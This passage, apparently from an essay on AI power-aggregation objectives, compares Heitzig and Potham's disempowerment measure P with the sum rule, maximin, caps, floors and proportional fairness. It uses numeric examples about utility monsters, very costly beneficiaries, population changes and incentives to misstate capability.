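Heitzig and Potham say their approach prevents utility monsters from dominating because the chance of attaining a goal lies between 0 and 1. But this limit applies to each goal separately, not to the number of goals a person can attain. If each of Ada's extra options were a possible goal, a system that added up people's capability-based power would still give her all ten units.

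The way P combines people's power limits how much Ada's power can count. As her power grows, her term falls from 1 towards 0, and it can't go below 0 however many goals she can attain. At 11 bits it is already about 0.0005, so even unlimited further power for her would count for less in P than giving 0.001 bits to someone who has none.

A footnote in the 2025 paper illustrates this with option counts. Suppose one person loses one of 100 options. At ξ = 1, two extra options for someone else with 100 would make up for the loss, but someone with 200 would need five (three under the sum rule). If the other person had 10,000 options, no number of extra ones would be enough, because their whole term is 0.0001, and even removing it would not offset the 0.000101 that the loss adds. The sum rule would accept the trade for 102 extra options.

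### When P still favours one person

Heitzig and Potham expect P to favour an equal split between two similar people unless power grows too steeply with resources. In the earlier example, where m units are worth m²/10 bits to either person, P favours an equal split at ξ = 1 only if the system has more than about 5.9 units. With ten units, total disempowerment is 0.35 if the system splits them evenly and 1.001 if it gives them all to one person, so P favours sharing. With four units, an even split gives each person 0.4 bits and total disempowerment is 1.52. Giving one person everything lowers the total to 1.33, so P favours that instead. For P to favour sharing four units, ξ would have to exceed about 2.2.

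Interference can have the same effect. When a rod connected Ada's and Ben's dials and each had a power of 100, they had about half a bit each, and disabling Ben raised Ada to 3.33 bits. For these figures, the formula with ξ = 1 gives a total of 1.42 with both active and 1.10 with Ben disabled. A lower total is better, so the system would disable him, as it would under the sum rule. At ξ = 2 it would leave both active, though the margin would be narrow.

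P also gives odd results when the number of people can change. Each additional person adds a positive term to the sum, so P falls when someone is born, even if that person has a very high but finite number of bits. If the system compared populations of different sizes, it would rank an empty world highest, because the sum would be zero and P infinite. Heitzig and Potham avoid this in their calculations by fixing the set of people in advance. They expect questions of population ethics to arise in very large applications.

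With a fixed set of people, a person who dies stays in the sum as someone with almost no power, so the system scores higher by keeping them alive. If the dead dropped out of the sum, killing someone could raise P. Dividing the sum by the number of people would remove the bias against births, but it would conflict with disempowerment focus, because adding one all-powerful person would improve the score.

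### Maximin, floors, caps and weights

Maximin favours the arrangement that gives the most to the person who has least. In the ten-unit example, Ada gets 4.76 units and Ben 5.24, which leaves them with 5.24 bits each. P approaches the same split as ξ grows without limit. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing outcomes for the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, contrast its absolute priority for the worse off with utilitarianism, which gives them none, and look for theories in between.

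A guaranteed floor is a more modest change, in which the system first gives everyone a minimum and then maximises the sum. If Ben is guaranteed 2 bits, he gets two units and Ada gets eight, for a total of 10.8 bits. The floor lowers the total by only 0.2 bits, but Ada still has 8.8 bits to Ben's 2.

Heitzig and Potham mention a different kind of floor, on the long-term aggregate. The AI system could serve whoever is currently using it, as long as its actions aren't expected to reduce people's aggregate power in the long run. They warn that constraints of this kind can be impossible to satisfy. A floor on the aggregate also doesn't guarantee anything to a particular person. At ξ = 1, the system could still take one person's last choice if two others gained enough.

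A cap limits how many of a person's bits count. With a cap of 6 bits, Ada gets 5.45 units and Ben gets the remaining 4.55. But the right cap depends on the budget. With a cap of 11 bits or more, Ada gets everything, and with a cap of 5, almost half a unit goes unused. The sum rule still applies below the cap, so the people who are hardest to empower are served last.

Weighting people differently doesn't solve the problem when returns are constant. If each of Ben's bits counts 1.05 times as much as one of Ada's, Ada still gets all ten units. At 1.1 the two are tied, and at any higher weight Ben gets everything. Yang and colleagues, who weighted the user and the bystander equally, point out that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

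### Multiplying people's bits

The system could also maximise the product of people's bits, which economists and engineers call *proportional fairness*. (The sum rule multiplies people's option counts, which is different.) The scheduler for mobile phones described earlier applies the same principle to data rates. For Ada and Ben, the product is

1.1x × 1.0 × (10 − x)

The rates only multiply the result by a constant, so the best division is 5 and 5 for any constant rates, as long as both people start with nothing. Practising, buying worthless switches or breaking the other person's tools would therefore not change how many units anyone receives.

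The product also protects people who would otherwise lose everything. If Ben has no bits, the product is zero no matter how many Ada has. With the connected dials, a system that maximised the product would leave both people active, since ½ × ½ is more than 3.33 × 0. It would also divide resources evenly in the example with increasing returns, whatever the budget.

But the same feature causes trouble when the system can't help someone. If one person is in a coma and no available resource would give them any options, the product is zero for every division, so the rule can't compare how well the divisions serve everyone else. The designers would have to leave that person out of the calculation. Small scores also have a large effect. Raising someone from 0.001 bits to 0.002 doubles the product, just as raising Ada from 10 bits to 20 does, so a tiny measurement error near zero could greatly change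 the result.

### People who are very costly to empower

Rules that protect weaker people can fail in the opposite way from the sum rule, by giving nearly all of the resource to someone who gains almost nothing from it. Suppose Vera has a severe disability, and each unit of the resource gives her only 0.01 bits. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) studies how much of the highest possible total is lost when a planner chooses a fair division, under both proportional fairness and maximin. The table compares this loss when the system shares ten units between Ada and Ben and when it shares them between Ada and Vera.

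| Rule | Ben's units | Total with Ben (bits) | Vera's units | Total with Vera (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 0 | 11.00 | 0 | 11.00 |
| P with ξ = 1 | 5.17 | 10.48 | 3.80 | 6.86 |
| Product of bits | 5.00 | 10.50 | 5.00 | 5.55 |
| Maximin | 5.24 | 10.48 | 9.91 | 0.20 |

Protecting Ben reduces the total by less than 5% under any of these rules. Protecting Vera reduces it by 38% under P, about half under the product rule and 98% under maximin. Maximin gives her 99% of the resource and leaves each person with about 0.1 bits, roughly what a single switch provides if its lamp ends up in the wrong state nearly one time in three.

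In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) makes this objection to the maximin principle, which the philosopher John Rawls had proposed for distributing goods. Arrow imagines medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that everyone else falls into poverty. Maximin would apparently require society to adopt them.

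Rawls replied that such cases wouldn't occur in practice, because improving the prospects of better-off people continually improves those of the worst-off too. Arrow finds this clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and the taxes of the rich at the same time. He adds that if everyone's satisfaction did rise together, maximin and the sum of utilities would recommend the same policies. So if capable people did help everyone, maximin would do no harm, but it would also be unnecessary.

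P appears to be a compromise in the table, but its treatment of Vera depends heavily on the budget.

| Budget | Ada's units | Vera's units | Ada's bits | Vera's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 93.0 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 15.1 | 984.9 | 16.6 | 9.8 |

With a budget below about 6.2 units, the system gives Vera nothing. Once Ada has enough power for her term to be very small, almost every further unit goes to Vera. With a budget of 100 units, Vera gets 93%. The product rule would never give her more than half. If she were one of a hundred people who all started with nothing and had constant rates, it would give her 1%.

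It is hard to say how much of this spending would be a mistake. Chappell finds it plausible to give everything to a monster in agony, but each unit spares that monster a year of terrible suffering, while a unit gives Vera only a hundredth of a bit. But an unreliable switch might be Vera's only way to answer a question, and bits don't measure how much that is worth to her. Losing many bits may also matter very little to Ada if her extra options are patterns of lights.

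Doctors face a similar choice when they don't have enough equipment for everyone. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, note that medical standards normally give more priority to the worst-off patients, but shift towards saving the most lives in a crisis. They develop rules that make this shift gradually. In the simplest, society's score is a weighted average of the mean and the minimum chance of survival, and the weight on the minimum equals the score itself:

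score = mean ÷ (1 + mean − minimum)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a ventilator doubles a patient's chance of survival, and two patients have chances of 20% and 40% without it. Giving it to the stronger patient makes their chances 20% and 80%, with a mean of 50% and a score of 0.385. Giving it to the weaker patient makes both chances 40%, with a higher score of 0.400, so the weaker patient gets it. If a worse epidemic halves all of these chances, the score is 0.217 for treating the stronger patient and 0.200 for treating the weaker one, so the stronger patient gets it.

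Echenique and colleagues also explain that a planner can't always switch between two fixed rules, because following either one can produce a score at which the other applies. Suppose the planner maximises the mean when society's score is below 0.45, and the minimum otherwise. Maximising the mean favours the stronger of the original two patients and gives a score of 0.5, which is too high for that rule to apply. Maximising the minimum favours the weaker patient and gives a score of 0.4, which is too low for that rule.

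P also becomes less averse to inequality when people have little power, because halving everyone's bits has the same effect on its rankings as halving ξ. This explains why Vera gets nothing from a budget of 5 and nearly everything from a budget of 1,000. Some people would want a rule that does the opposite and protects the weakest most when times are hard. Echenique and colleagues also analyse such rules, and cite governments that responded to crises by shifting education spending towards vulnerable students.

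### Staying weak or seeming weak

The sum rule rewards people for having a high conversion rate, or for lowering someone else's. The alternatives change these incentives. The table shows how many bits Ada would actually have if the system believed she gained 0.5 bits per unit instead of 1.1, and how many she would have if she halved Ben's rate by breaking his tools.

| Rule | Honest | Ada seems weaker | Ada breaks Ben's tools |
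|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 11.0 | 0 | 11.0 |
| P with ξ = 1 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Product of bits | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Maximin | 5.2 | 7.3 | 3.4 |

Under P and maximin, Ada benefits from seeming less capable than she is, for example by leaving machines switched off while the system measures her. But she also has a reason to keep Ben's tools working, because if he becomes moderately weaker, the system gives him more of the resource and her less. Under P, however, if Ada did so much damage that Ben's rate fell below about 0.03 bits per unit, helping him would be so inefficient that she would receive more than before.

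The product rule gives people no reason to misstate their rate, but they can still gain by hiding what they already have. Suppose Ada starts with 5.5 bits from her own machines and Ben starts with none. If the system counts the machines, it gives her only 2.5 of the ten units, and she ends up with 8.25 bits. If she hides them, she gets five units and ends up with 11 bits.

Being weaker is less attractive than seeming weaker, but these rules reduce how much a person loses by it. Suppose Ada lets a machine worth 1 bit rust away. Under P, if the resource is still divided between her and Ben, the system partly compensates her with extra units, so she loses only about 0.48 bits and Ben loses about the same amount because of her neglect. She also keeps only part of the benefit of improving. Raising her rate from 1.1 to 1.2 would add 0.5 bits if she always received five units, but it adds only 0.29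 under P and 0.22 under maximin.

Ada can still gain by adding claimants, and now she can do so even when returns are constant. Under P, each company she set up would count as someone with no power. If ten companies replaced Ada and kept her rate, Ben's allotment would fall from 5.17 units to 0.87. He would get 0.91 under the product rule and 0.99 under maximin.

All of these calculations assume that the system may redistribute everything, including what people have built for themselves. Arrow shares this assumption, which he calls "asset egalitarianism", but notes that many people believe individuals are entitled to what they create. He adds that the two views differ much less in practice, because people who can't keep any of what they produce have less reason to produce it.
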